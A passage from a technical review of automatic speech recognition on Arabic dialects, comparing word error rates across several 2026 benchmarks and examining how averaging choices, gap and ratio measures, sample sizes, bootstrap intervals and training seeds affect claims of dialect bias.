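The error rates by country show how much the source of the recordings matters. The lowest error rates on Levantine speech are 11.2% for Syria, 21.6% for Lebanon, 27.2% for Jordan and 45.6% for Palestine. The Syrian figure is almost as low as the one for MSA. Most Levantine test speech comes from MASC, a set of captioned videos mostly in MSA, which probably means that many of the speakers labelled Syrian were speaking fairly formally.

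On a separate small set of speech from Damascus, all 14 models had a word error rate between 47.9% and 56.0%, although their error rates on the other Syrian speech ranged from 11.2% to 34.2%. Their character error rates on the Damascus set were also similar, at 13% to 16%. Since models of such different quality did about equally badly, the most likely cause is that the reference transcripts use a spelling that none of them produces.

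Error rates can differ widely between recordings of the same dialect, and Tunisian is the clearest example. SeamlessM4T v2, a model from Meta, had a word error rate of 17.4% on the Tunisian development recordings and 80.6% on the test recordings. The development recordings are a few minutes of speech from MASC, and the test recordings come from two other collections.

### Almieyar: describing pictures

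Most of these benchmarks use broadcasts or online videos, which developers may already have used to train their recognisers. Ghahroodi and colleagues recorded new speech in 17 dialects for Almieyar. A native speaker coordinated the work on each dialect and chose pictures on ten topics, such as food, markets and festivals. Speakers described each picture for 30 to 60 seconds in response to five prompts, on subjects such as the cultural setting or the colours and mood. They then corrected an automatic transcript of their speech, and the coordinator reviewed it. The recordings total 13.7 hours, about 50 minutes per dialect. Almieyar includes the first published test of Ahwazi Arabic, a dialect of Iran's Khuzestan province.

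The researchers tested 12 recognisers without further training and grouped the dialects into six families. The table shows the WER of four of the recognisers. GPT-4o-transcribe is from OpenAI and Voxtral is from the French company Mistral.

| Family | Countries or varieties | GPT-4o-transcribe | Voxtral-Mini-4B | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi and Ahwazi | Iraq, Khuzestan | 28.3 | 44.4 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
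| Sudanese | Sudan | 30.6 | 35.8 | 44.2 | 56.1 |
| Levantine | Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria | 33.6 | 47.1 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
| Maghrebi | Algeria, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia | 34.9 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| Gulf | Bahrain, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Yemen | 36.4 | 35.7 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Egyptian | Egypt | 49.7 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 43.9 |

Error rates can differ more between dialects in the same family than between families. Ghahroodi and colleagues found gaps of up to 16.8 points between Maghrebi dialects and 12.8 points between Gulf dialects, while GPT-4o-transcribe's averages for the five families other than Egyptian lie within about eight points of one another. A family's average can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate for a particular dialect.

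The ranking of dialect families by error rate also depends on the recogniser. Egyptian speech had the highest error rate for three of the systems in the table and the lowest for SeamlessM4T v2, which Meta trained on Egyptian Arabic as a separate variety.

Ghahroodi and colleagues warn that 50 minutes per dialect is too little to separate systems with similar scores. The small number of speakers may be an even greater limitation. The paper reports about 50 minutes of speech both per dialect and per speaker, and if both figures are right, each dialect has only one or two speakers. The high Egyptian error rate could then come from one person or one microphone. The automatic first drafts may also have influenced the reference transcripts, since speakers correcting a draft are likely to leave acceptable spellings as they are. That would favour any recogniser that spells like the one that made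 the drafts.

### Twelve systems on 120 hours

Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (*Sada-ASR*, October 2026) compared 12 recognisers on 120 hours of speech, nearly nine times as much as in Almieyar. They work for EchoNova AI, a Dubai company that sells customer-service voice agents, and one of the 12 systems, Sada-ASR, is the company's own. The test has 53,597 clips of at most 30 seconds, in MSA and eight dialects from the Gulf, Egypt and the Levant.

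| Variety | Sada-ASR (WER, %) | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 (WER, %) | Whisper large-v3 (WER, %) | Highest of the 12 (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Egyptian | 9.5 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Kuwaiti | 14.3 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Saudi | 14.7 | 16.9 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| Qatari | 15.8 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Omani | 16.1 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| Emirati | 18.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45.3 |
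| Syrian | 20.2 | 20.0 | 39.6 | 49.7 |
| Lebanese | 25.0 | 23.1 | 45.4 | 56.7 |

The highest error rate on MSA (15.3%) was lower than the lowest on Lebanese (23.1%). All 12 systems made the most errors on Lebanese, and 11 of them made fewer errors on Egyptian than on any other dialect. Systems from companies as different as Google, Nvidia and EchoNova therefore did well and badly on largely the same recordings.

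Sada-ASR, whose developers ran the test, had the lowest error rate on seven of the nine varieties. Microsoft's service writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters, and users can't turn this off. The references spell numbers out, so the scoring counts correct numbers as errors. The developers therefore compared the two systems again on clips with no digits, number words or Latin letters in the reference or either output. Sada-ASR's overall lead fell from 1.83 points to 0.74, and its lead on MSA from 1.38 points to 0.23. Without hesitation sounds such as "um", the overall lead was 0.49 points.

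Khaled and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the 14,686 source recordings rather than the clips, because clips from one recording share a speaker and a microphone. The 95% interval was 1.72 to 1.93 points for the overall lead and 0.65 to 0.83 points for the lead on the controlled clips. They also cut any phrase that a system repeated more than ten times in a row down to ten copies. This alone lowered the WER of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from 19.95% to 16.13%, because a few transcripts with long repetitions had inflated it. They published the scoring code and 20 hours of the test data, so others can check part of the results.

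A narrow confidence interval does not rule out bias in the reference transcripts. EchoNova has more than 100 in-house annotators who transcribe its training audio. If people with the same spelling habits also transcribed the test clips, Sada-ASR would have an advantage over its competitors because it learned those habits in training. Its controlled lead over Microsoft is less than a point, so this advantage could decide first place. It could not explain the order of the dialects, which is much the same for all the other companies' systems.

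Sada-ASR trailed Microsoft's system by 1.9 points on Lebanese, partly because of spelling. It often replaced dialect spellings with formal ones, for example by writing "a lot" with the MSA consonant "th" where the Lebanese reference has "t". It did so 265 times with that word, and Microsoft's system never did. When the researchers counted such pairs of letters as equal, the gap shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Sada-ASR also left out more repeated and short words than Microsoft's system.

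Sada-ASR's overall WER of 11.7% is lower than the WER in most rows of the table because MSA makes up 41.6% of the test audio. The unweighted average over the nine varieties is 15.5%. The test also omits Maghrebi, Iraqi, Sudanese and Yemeni speech, which includes most of the varieties with the highest error rates in Arab Voices.

### Dictation in Emirati and Saudi Arabic

*Beyond Word Error Rate*, a November 2026 study by researchers at a company that makes dictation software, found much higher error rates on Emirati speech. The researchers streamed recordings to 11 systems at the speed of speech, as a phone would. The three Arabic sets have 20 clips each. The MSA clips are sentences read by Egyptians, the Saudi clips are from television, and the Emirati clips are from the Casablanca dataset.

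At their default settings, the systems had word error rates (WER) of 2.6% to 14.3% on MSA, 27.7% to 39.1% on Saudi Arabic and 48.8% to 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Depending on the system, 50% to 75% of the Emirati clips had at least half their words wrong. All 11 systems had a WER above 30% on 21 of the 220 clips, which covered seven languages. Of those 21 clips, 14 were Emirati and 6 were Saudi, so switching to another product would not help those speakers. Choosing a regional setting such as "Arabic (Emirates)", where a company offered one, made almost no difference.

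ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, offers an option that removes fillers and repetitions from transcripts. Turning it on lowered the error rate on quiet English from 12.8% to 5.1%, but raised it from 34.8% to 66.0% on Saudi Arabic and from 61.8% to 79.4% on Emirati Arabic.

The ranking of the systems on Emirati speech is unreliable because the sample is so small. All the published Emirati word error rates are multiples of 1/170, so the 20 clips probably contain about 170 words, and the best and worst systems differ by about 22 words. The finding that all the systems did badly is more reliable. Spelling may account for some of the errors, since the character error rates were only 15% to 27%. The researchers note that these rates don't prove this, because Arabic attaches short words to longer ones, so one wrong letter can make the whole unit count as wrong.

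### Where the rankings disagree

All five tests included Whisper large-v3, so the recordings can be compared with the model held constant. The table leaves out Almieyar because its results are for dialect families rather than countries.

| Variety | Casablanca (WER, %) | Arab Voices (WER, %) | Sada-ASR test (WER, %) | Dictation test (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | | 15.6 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Syrian | | 14.3 | 39.6 | |
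| Lebanese | | 29.2 | 45.4 | |
| Kuwaiti | | 30.9 | 31.0 | |
| Egyptian | 49.0 | 35.7 | 28.1 | |
| Jordanian | 39.7 | 41.3 | | |
| Palestinian | 50.2 | 53.8 | | |
| Emirati | 52.9 | 59.5 | 37.2 | 60.0 |
| Yemeni | 59.5 | 59.1 (Sanaani), 77.1 (Ta'izzi-Adeni) | | |
| Saudi | | 105.9 (Hijazi), 113.9 (Najdi) | 31.1 | 37.1 |
| Moroccan | 83.1 | 120.4 | | |
| Algerian | 84.1 | 116.9 | | |
| Mauritanian | 85.7 | 135.9 | | |

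Syrian and Lebanese are among the easiest dialects to recognize in Arab Voices and among the hardest in the Sada-ASR test. The two figures for Syrian differ by 25 points, more than the 17 points between Whisper's easiest and hardest dialects in the Sada-ASR test. The results probably differ because one set contains much more formal speech than the other.

Egyptian has the lowest error rate of the eight dialects in the Sada-ASR test and the second lowest, after Jordanian, in Casablanca. In Almieyar, however, it was the hardest dialect family for Whisper, at 56.8%. The Almieyar result is the least reliable of the three because it comes from few voices.

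Maghrebi Arabic seems to be very hard for current systems when it is quick and informal, but not much harder than other dialects when people speak carefully. In both Casablanca and Arab Voices, systems did worst on Moroccan, Algerian and Mauritanian speech. These results are only partly independent, because Arab Voices takes its Algerian and Mauritanian test speech largely from Casablanca, though its Moroccan speech comes mostly from MGB-5. In Almieyar, however, Whisper's error rate on the Maghrebi family was 50.0%, about the same as on the others. Almieyar's speakers were describing pictures, so they probably spoke more slowly and formally than the television drama characters in Casablanca. The Moroccan dialogue in Casablanca was the fastest of the eight countries, at 3.2 words a second.

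Arab Voices and the dictation test took their Saudi clips from the same collection of television programmes, yet Whisper's error rate was above 100% in Arab Voices and 37.1% in the dictation test. The dictation researchers cut the audio into segments at pauses before passing it to Whisper, which probably reduced runaway transcripts. Their 20 clips may also have been easier than average.

The three Emirati error rates between 53% and 60% were all measured on Casablanca, while the rate in the one independent test was 37.2%. Newer products show the same contrast. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a WER of 24.9% on the Emirati clips in the Sada-ASR test, while its live version had 48.8% on the Casablanca clips. This 24-point difference is more than twice the 10.5-point gap between Gemini's error rates on Emirati and Egyptian speech in the Sada-ASR test.

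### The Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard

Developers of Arabic recognisers often compare their systems on the Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard, a public table on Hugging Face. It ranks systems by the plain average of their WERs on six test sets: Common Voice (read MSA), MGB-2, the clean and noisy parts of MASC, Casablanca, and SADA (Saudi television speech, unrelated to Sada-ASR). On 10 October 2026, Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo ranked first with an average WER of 23.2%.

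Four of the six test sets are largely formal Arabic, so the average across all six is a poor measure of performance on dialects. Audar's WER averages 15.8% on those four and 38.0% on the other two, SADA and Casablanca. A developer can raise a system's rank by improving it only on formal Arabic.

On 27 July 2026 the maintainers changed the scoring rules. According to Khaled and colleagues, the new rules fix a fault in punctuation removal, collapse extra spaces, and join the word for "and" to the next word. Arabic writes "and" as a single letter attached to the word after it. If a recogniser left a space between them, the old rules counted a substitution and an insertion against a single reference word, while the new rules count no error. The maintainers did not rescore earlier entries, so older and newer rows in the same table follow different rules.

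This makes recent claims of progress hard to judge. Under the new rules, Sada-ASR averages 17.2%, six points below Audar's published score. The developers of another recogniser, Jais-ASR, report 22.9% without stating which rules they used. More than half of Sada-ASR's lead over Jais-ASR comes from the two MASC sets. On the clean one, Sada-ASR scores 5.4% and Jais-ASR 16.1%. The two systems tie at 9.6% on MGB-2 and differ by only 2.2 points on EchoNova's own MSA clips. The change in scoring could well explain much of the difference on MASC. Khaled and colleagues rightly call the comparison with published figures only indicative.

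The choice of scoring rules affects results on Casablanca too. Whisper large-v3 has a WER of 63.0% with the normalisation that Talafha and colleagues used, 69.5% without it, and 71.8% in figures based on the leaderboard's test sets. Later systems have lower error rates, with Jais-ASR at 46.6% and Sada-ASR at 41.7%. The best published result on these eight dialects still has about four errors for every ten words.

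## How summary tables compare the studies

Reviews of dialect bias often collect results from several studies in one table to show which groups' speech a recogniser transcribes least accurately. Those studies seldom used the same recordings, scoring rules or kind of average, and copying numbers from one paper to another introduces mistakes. Jimenez and Kern, who tested YouTube's Spanish captions, begin with a typical table of four earlier results: Tatman's for YouTube, Markl's for Google and for Amazon, and those of Droua-Hamdani and colleagues for their own Algerian recogniser.

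### Checking the entries against the originals

| Entry | As printed | From the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Service averaging about 16% WER | Google | Amazon |
| Service averaging about 34% WER | Amazon | Google |
| Women from Leeds | 0.9 (a WER of 90%) | probably 0.09 |
| Algiers, accuracy | 98.87% | 93.87% |
| Women from Georgia and New England | 0.56 and 0.49 | possibly the reverse |

The swapped company names are the most serious mistake. Markl found far fewer errors with Amazon's service, so a reader who trusted the printed labels would pick the less accurate service.

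In the part labelled "Google", the error rate for Leeds women is printed as 0.9, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.09. Every other rate in that part lies between 0.10 and 0.22, and Markl's estimate for Leeds as a whole is 12.6%. Correcting the figure would move Leeds women from the highest error rate of the 18 groups in that part to the lowest.

Droua-Hamdani and colleagues counted 13 errors in 212 words for Algiers, an accuracy of 93.87%. The reported 98.87% is probably a typo, since no whole number of errors in 212 words gives that figure. The higher figure ranks Algiers above Tizi-Ouzou (97.96%) instead of below it.

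The last entry is less certain. The rate for men is 37% in both Georgia and New England, so swapping the two figures for women would make the table agree with Tatman, who found the largest gender gaps in New Zealand and New England.

Even if every entry were correct, the four parts would not be comparable. The Algerian part gives accuracy, and the others give WER. The Algerian part's caption refers to Arabic dialects, although the speakers were reading MSA and differed only in accent. All the speakers read aloud, but some read single words chosen because their pronunciation varies, some read sentences and some read a fairy tale. The studies appeared in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the YouTube captions alone come from five years of uploads.

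Jimenez and Kern use Tatman's figures to compare languages. Their widest gap between Spanish varieties is 8 points, from 16% for Puerto Rico to 24% for Argentina, compared with Tatman's 25 points between Scotland and California. They conclude that YouTube's captions vary less across Spanish, though they add that YouTube may have improved since 2017. But the 25-point gap is for men only. The gap for women is 14 points, which is a fairer comparison because the Puerto Rican sample consists of five women. The material also differs, since the Spanish recordings are mostly read sentences, with conference talks for Mexico.

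Capital letters affect the Spanish gap too. The main results count a word as wrong if its capitals differ from the reference. When Jimenez and Kern ignored capitals, the gap shrank to 3.5 points, with error rates between 12.0% for Puerto Rican women and 15.5% for Mexico. Mexico went from second best to last, just behind Argentina at 15.4%. Mexico's reference transcripts are all in lower case, so if YouTube's captions left out most capitals, counting them would have raised the other countries' error rates but not Mexico's.

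### Averaging over words, recordings or speakers

A group's error rate depends on what the researcher averages over. Suppose a group has two speakers. Speaker A made one recording of 40 words with 4 errors and another of 10 words with 3 errors. Speaker B made one recording of 10 words with 6 errors.

- **Over words**, the group has 13 errors in 60 words, or 21.7%.
- **Over recordings**, the three rates are 10%, 30% and 60%, with a mean of 33.3%.
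- **Over speakers**, A averages 20% and B 60%, which gives 40%.

Averaging over words favours people who talk a lot, and averaging over recordings favours people who made many of them. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across speakers:

group WER = (1 / number of speakers) × Σ (mean WER of each speaker's recordings)

Studies that give each speaker equal weight do so mainly because two recordings of one person are not independent evidence about a group. A test that treats the recordings as independent can produce "significant" differences that come from a few voices. The drawback of equal weighting is that a speaker with one short, bad recording counts as much as one with a hundred good ones.

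The choice of averaging method probably explains why Jimenez and Kern report a WER of 20% for women in their summary but 28.5% in their regression, which works with individual sentences. Short sentences can have very high error rates, and they weigh more when every sentence counts equally. Their overall rate for Mexico, 18%, is also lower than the rates for both Mexican women (19%) and men (20%). No single averaging rule can produce that, so either they mixed rules or one of the figures is wrong.

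Table-makers also choose how to combine groups. A micro-average pools all the words, so large groups dominate it, while a macro-average gives each group equal weight. In the Sada-ASR test by Khaled and colleagues, Nvidia's Arabic FastConformer has a lower error rate than Whisper large-v3 by micro-average (25.97% against 26.57%) but a higher one by macro-average (32.93% against 32.56%). FastConformer is better on MSA, which makes up two-fifths of the audio, and slightly worse on the dialects taken together.

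The macro-average depends on how the researcher divides the groups. Five of the nine varieties in that test are from the Gulf, so Gulf speech gets five-ninths of the weight. Sada-ASR's macro-average is 15.5% over the nine varieties, but it would be 13.4% if MSA, Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine were weighted equally.

### Gaps, ratios and the choice of reference group

Researchers have not settled on one measure of unequal service. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies and sorts the measures into six families, which correspond to seven definitions of fairness. Most dialect studies simply compare error rates, but researchers still have to choose the reference group and whether to subtract or divide the rates.

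Three systems from the Sada-ASR test show how much depends on this. The dialect rate is the plain mean of the eight dialects.

| Measure | Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER on MSA (%) | 5.61 | 6.99 | 14.66 |
| Mean WER on dialects (%) | 16.76 | 18.21 | 34.80 |
| Dialects minus MSA (points) | 11.2 | 11.2 | 20.1 |
| Dialects divided by MSA | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
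| Worst variety minus best (points) | 19.4 | 16.1 | 30.8 |
| Worst minus best, as a share of the worst (%) | 78 | 70 | 68 |

Of the three systems, Whisper performs least evenly across MSA and dialect when measured by the absolute gap, but most evenly when measured by the ratio. Khaled and colleagues cite the ratio when they decline to claim that Sada-ASR degrades less than its competitors from MSA to dialect.

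The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts errors or correct words. Sada-ASR's accuracy on dialects (100 minus the WER) is 88% of its accuracy on MSA, while Whisper's is 76%. Sada-ASR therefore looks more even by the accuracy ratio as well as by the absolute gap. The absolute gap is the same for errors and correct words, which helps when some studies publish accuracy and others WER.

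The absolute gap is more informative for someone correcting transcripts. With Whisper, a dialect speaker has about 20 more errors to fix per 100 words than an MSA speaker, and with Sada-ASR about 11 more. The ratio is better for checking whether improvements benefit all groups proportionally. If a new version halves every group's errors, the gap halves and the ratio stays the same. If it removes three errors per 100 words from every group, the gap stays the same and the ratio rises. Sada-ASR is the better choice for a dialect speaker because it makes less than half as many errors on dialects as Whisper, but neither the gap nor the ratio shows this.

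Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared such measures on Dutch speech. They trained a recogniser on ordinary adult speech and tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. They then trained it again with copies of the recordings, some faster or slower and some with distorted frequencies. The table gives the results for people talking to a machine.

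| Group or measure | Plain training | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers (WER, %) | 38.6 | 26.4 |
| Older adults (WER, %) | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Children (WER, %) | 48.7 | 38.4 |
| Non-native teenagers (WER, %) | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Non-native adults (WER, %) | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| Average gap to the best group (points) | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| Average gap to standard adult speakers (points) | 25.5 | 21.5 |
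| Average gap to the best group, relative to its WER | 0.34 | 0.71 |

Recognition improved for every group, but most for teenagers, so the gap to the best group grew while the gap to the standard adult speakers shrank. A developer could describe the same change as an increase or a reduction in bias.

Measuring the gap to a standard group can also be misleading. On this task, the small version of Whisper had an average gap of only 1.6 points, but its WER was 54% on the standard speakers and about 56% on the others. In addition, the standard speakers' recordings were telephone conversations, which are harder to transcribe than commands to a machine.

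Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and standard deviation of the error rates, along with a relative gap to the best-served group. In the table, this gap doubles even though the system improved for every group, so it is safe to use only alongside the error rates.

Similar names also make the measures easy to confuse. Veliche and colleagues define the relative WER gap as the highest rate minus the lowest, divided by the highest. If one group's error rate is twice another's, the gap is 50%, and if it is ten times as high, the gap is 90%, so the measure can never reach 100%. Herron and colleagues divide by the dataset average, so their "WER gap" can exceed 100%. Faisal and colleagues' entropy index uses a different scale.

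### How many speakers a comparison needs

Small groups produce gaps by chance. Herron and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of speakers that a study needs in each group:

n > 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researcher wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the error rate between speakers. z_α comes from the significance level, which limits how often the test reports a gap that does not exist. z_β comes from the power, the chance of detecting a real gap.

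Herron and colleagues assume 95% confidence, 80% power, a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points. With z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 0.15² / 0.10², or about 35 speakers per group. They describe the test as one-sided, meaning it looks for a gap in only one direction, but 1.96 is the value for a two-sided test. A one-sided test uses z_α = 1.645, which gives about 28 speakers per group. The two-sided test is safer because researchers often do not know beforehand which group will do worse.

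Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest gap that a study of a given size can reliably detect, with the same assumptions.

| Speakers per group | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Example of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | the Pacific Northwest study |
| 8 | 21 | men or women from one region in Tatman's study |
| 11 | 18 | one city in Markl's study |
| 16 | 15 | one region in Tatman's study |
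| 35 | 10 | |
| 141 | 5 | roughly the Black and white groups in Fair-Speech |

A study needs four times as many speakers to detect a gap half as large. It would need almost 400 speakers of each variety to distinguish two that differ by 3 points, as the best and worst Arabic varieties in SD-QA do.

The number of speakers needed depends as much on the standard deviation as on the gap, and the standard deviation varies between tests. Markl found reliable differences of 5 to 9 points on Amazon's service with about 11 speakers per city, fewer than the table seems to require. Everyone in that study was 16 and read the same story, and the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of only about 5 points among speakers from the same city. With so little variation, 11 speakers per city are enough to detect a gap of about 6 points. Herron and colleagues explain that recording each person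 for longer helps only up to a point, because it makes each speaker's error rate more precise but does not reduce the real differences between speakers.

### Intervals and regression in the Fair-Speech study

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular sample. The researcher draws recordings or speakers at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates the result, repeats the procedure about a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If each speaker made dozens of recordings and the researcher draws recordings instead of speakers, the interval will usually be too narrow.

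Veliche and colleagues combined bootstrap intervals with a regression model that separates differences between groups from differences between individual speakers. It treats the number of errors as a random count that follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. For recording *j* by speaker *i* it has an expected number of errors λ, where

log λᵢⱼ = log Nᵢⱼ + μ + rᵢ + θxᵢⱼ

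- **N** is the number of words in the recording, so longer recordings have more expected errors.
- **μ** is the effect of the speaker's group, for example an age group.
- **r** is the speaker's own effect, which the model assumes to follow a bell curve around zero.
- **θx** covers any other measured influence.

Statisticians call a model with both group and individual effects "mixed-effects". Because this one works with logarithms, the effects multiply. If a group's typical error rate is 4%, the expected number of errors in a ten-word command is 0.4 for a typical member and 0.8 for a speaker whose own effect doubles the errors. The difference between two groups' μ therefore gives the ratio of their error rates, not the gap in percentage points. If the 95% interval for the ratio excludes 1, the difference is statistically significant.

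Veliche and colleagues applied the model to their most accurate recogniser, trained on two million hours of video. The table lists the resulting ratios beside the ratios of the plain error rates.

| Comparison | Plain WERs (%) | Plain ratio | Ratio from the regression | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to Asian speakers | 4.90 and 4.21 | 1.16 | 1.81 | 1.55–2.11 |
| Hispanic to Black speakers | 5.09 and 4.90 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.47–0.62 |
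| Men to women | 5.75 and 3.82 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.26–1.53 |
| Non-native to native speakers | 4.71 and 4.66 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Middle to low income | 4.54 and 4.95 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.08–1.33 |

Three comparisons change direction. For example, Hispanic speakers have the highest plain error rate of the seven ethnic groups, but in the regression their error rate is about half that of Black speakers.

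The two methods probably give different results because plain averages include extreme cases in full, while the regression attributes much of an extreme rate to the individual and so comes closer to comparing typical members. If nine people in a group of ten have an error rate of 2% and one has 30%, the average is 4.8%, although the typical member has 2%. In a second group where all ten have 4%, the average is lower but the typical member has a higher error rate. Both results are useful, and a summary table that copied only one column would omit the other.

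The regression does not remove every distortion. Veliche and colleagues describe models that each had one demographic trait as the main factor, so the model for gender may not have adjusted for ethnicity. Seven ethnic groups also give 21 pairs to compare, and about one pair would look significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. The ratios for Black speakers are too far from 1 for that to matter, but a result such as 0.82 with an upper limit of 0.94 is less certain.

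### What the reanalysis changed

Herron and colleagues first repeated the plain comparison on Fair-Speech with three other recognisers, and the results made them suspicious. Men had about twice the error rate of women, a much larger difference than in most studies. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, although voices change little in middle age. Several groups of non-native speakers had lower error rates than average, but native speakers did not.

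They then removed recordings with strong background noise, and speakers and recordings with extreme error rates, before comparing groups that matched in every recorded trait but one. Only the differences between Black and white speakers remained. Veliche and colleagues had explained the gender gap by saying that women tend to speak in a more standard way. But the dataset contains more recordings from Black men than from Black women, and uneven groups now seem a better explanation for much of the gap.

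The puzzling result for native speakers had a similar explanation. When Herron and colleagues split the native speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers were recognised less accurately than the rest. Their higher error rate raised the overall rate for native speakers, which made recognition seem more accurate for non-native speakers.

Matching can leave few speakers in each group. Four age groups, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income levels and two language backgrounds make 336 combinations, and the dataset has 593 speakers. Herron and colleagues merged some categories, but many of the matched groups are still small, so a difference that disappears on average may exist in some of them. Removing extreme speakers is also debatable. If a recogniser fails completely for certain people, leaving them out hides part of the harm, so a study should report results with and without them.

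Others may not be able to repeat the calculation, because Herron and colleagues averaged by speaker and a later study reports that Fair-Speech has no speaker identifier. The two studies may have used different copies of the data.

### Training the same system twice

That later study concerns a source of uncertainty that bootstrap intervals leave out. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained the same recogniser, Granite-Speech 2B, six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training recordings.

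The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice. For Black speakers in Fair-Speech, they differed by up to 4.68 points, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide. A developer who tested only on audiobooks would have had no reason to choose one version over another, though some performed much worse than others for Black speakers.

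Ginjala and colleagues measure inequality by the normalised gap, which is the highest group WER minus the lowest, divided by the overall WER. They calculate that if two systems are each trained once, their normalised gaps on Fair-Speech's ethnic groups must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what the random seed alone can cause. If both systems have an overall WER of 10%, the difference between the highest and lowest group WER must be more than 3 percentage points larger in one system than in the other.

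The same experiment weakens a conclusion from their earlier comparison of nine models, which attributed differences between accents mainly to how much each system compresses the audio. This time they varied the compression and kept everything else the same. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the normalised gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For accents, the seed accounted for 91.0% and compression for 1.1%, although the result for accents was not quite statistically significant. Compression did explain most of the variation by age and gender.

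With 960 hours of training data, which included more varied recordings, the random seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 of 30 with 460 hours. The threshold for ethnic groups fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. These thresholds come from six runs of one model, and Ginjala and colleagues warn that researchers have to re-estimate them for each set-up. The experiment also covers only further training of a finished model, so it cannot show how much two versions trained from scratch would differ.

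### The columns a sound table needs

Most of these choices fit into a few columns when applied to Jimenez and Kern's four examples. In the table below, the Amazon and Google rates are Markl's estimates for an average speaking rate, the YouTube rates are averaged across men and women, and the Algerian rates come from the study's error counts.

| System and year of study | Recordings | Speakers per group | Lowest WER (%) | Highest WER (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
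|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian recogniser, 2012 | MSA sentences, read | 2 to 24 | 0 (Jijel) | 27.9 (Ghardaia) | 28 | undefined |
| YouTube captions, 2017 | single words, home videos | 16 | 34.0 (California) | 53.5 (Scotland) | 20 | 1.6 |
| Amazon, 2022 | fairy tale, read | about 11 | 11.2 (Cambridge) | 20.2 (Belfast) | 9 | 1.8 |
| Google, 2022 | fairy tale, read | about 11 | 30.0 (Leeds) | 44.1 (Belfast) | 14 | 1.5 |

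The Algerian row has no ratio because calculating one would mean dividing by an error rate of zero. Amazon has a smaller gap than Google but a larger ratio, and the same is true of Sada-ASR compared with Whisper. The table needs to include both error rates so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

A column for uncertainty should follow the column for the gap. Based on Markl's standard error for Amazon, the difference between Belfast and Cambridge is roughly 5 to 13 points. That range does not account for Belfast being chosen as the worst of nine cities, which tends to exaggerate the gap. When researchers train their own systems, the table should also give the number of training runs. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial service, but they can give the date they tested it.

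The table also needs to state the averaging unit, the normalisation rules and the metric. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested five commercial services on sentences that mix English with Egyptian or Saudi Arabic, among other language pairs, and scored the transcripts by WER and by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. On the Arabic recordings, the services ranked in the same order on both measures, but the differences between them were about three times as large in WER, because it counts an English word written in Arabic letters as an error. The factor of three is only rough because the two scales differ.

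Finally, a table should give the rate at which human transcribers disagree, because the more they disagree, the larger a difference in WER must be to mean anything. Veliche and colleagues estimated the error in Fair-Speech's reference transcripts at 1.47% after several rounds of checking. Transcribers of the Moroccan recordings in MGB-5 differed on about 45% of the words.

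## What the Arabic and English findings share, and where they differ

Recognisers transcribe Mainstream US English better than African American English, and Modern Standard Arabic better than the dialects people speak at home. Researchers give similar explanations for both languages: too little dialect speech in the training data, the dialects' distance from the standard variety, recognisers' tendency to rewrite dialect as standard language, and benchmarks that contain little dialect. The evidence about training data is the most direct, because researchers can change the data and measure the effect.

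### Training data

Djanibekov, Toyin and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition*, ran such an experiment with ArTST, a recogniser built only for Arabic. ArTST learns first from unmatched speech and text (pretraining), then from recordings with transcripts (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained one version on mostly formal Al Jazeera broadcasts and another on a mixture of MSA and dialects, then fine-tuned both on the same recordings.

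| Test speech | Pretrained on MSA (WER, %) | Pretrained on MSA and dialects (WER, %) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA (MGB-2) | 12.8 | 12.4 | −0.4 |
| Egyptian (MGB-3) | 37.1 | 33.2 | −3.9 |
| Moroccan (MGB-5) | 49.4 | 48.9 | −0.5 |
| Saudi television (SADA) | 39.2 | 29.9 | −9.3 |
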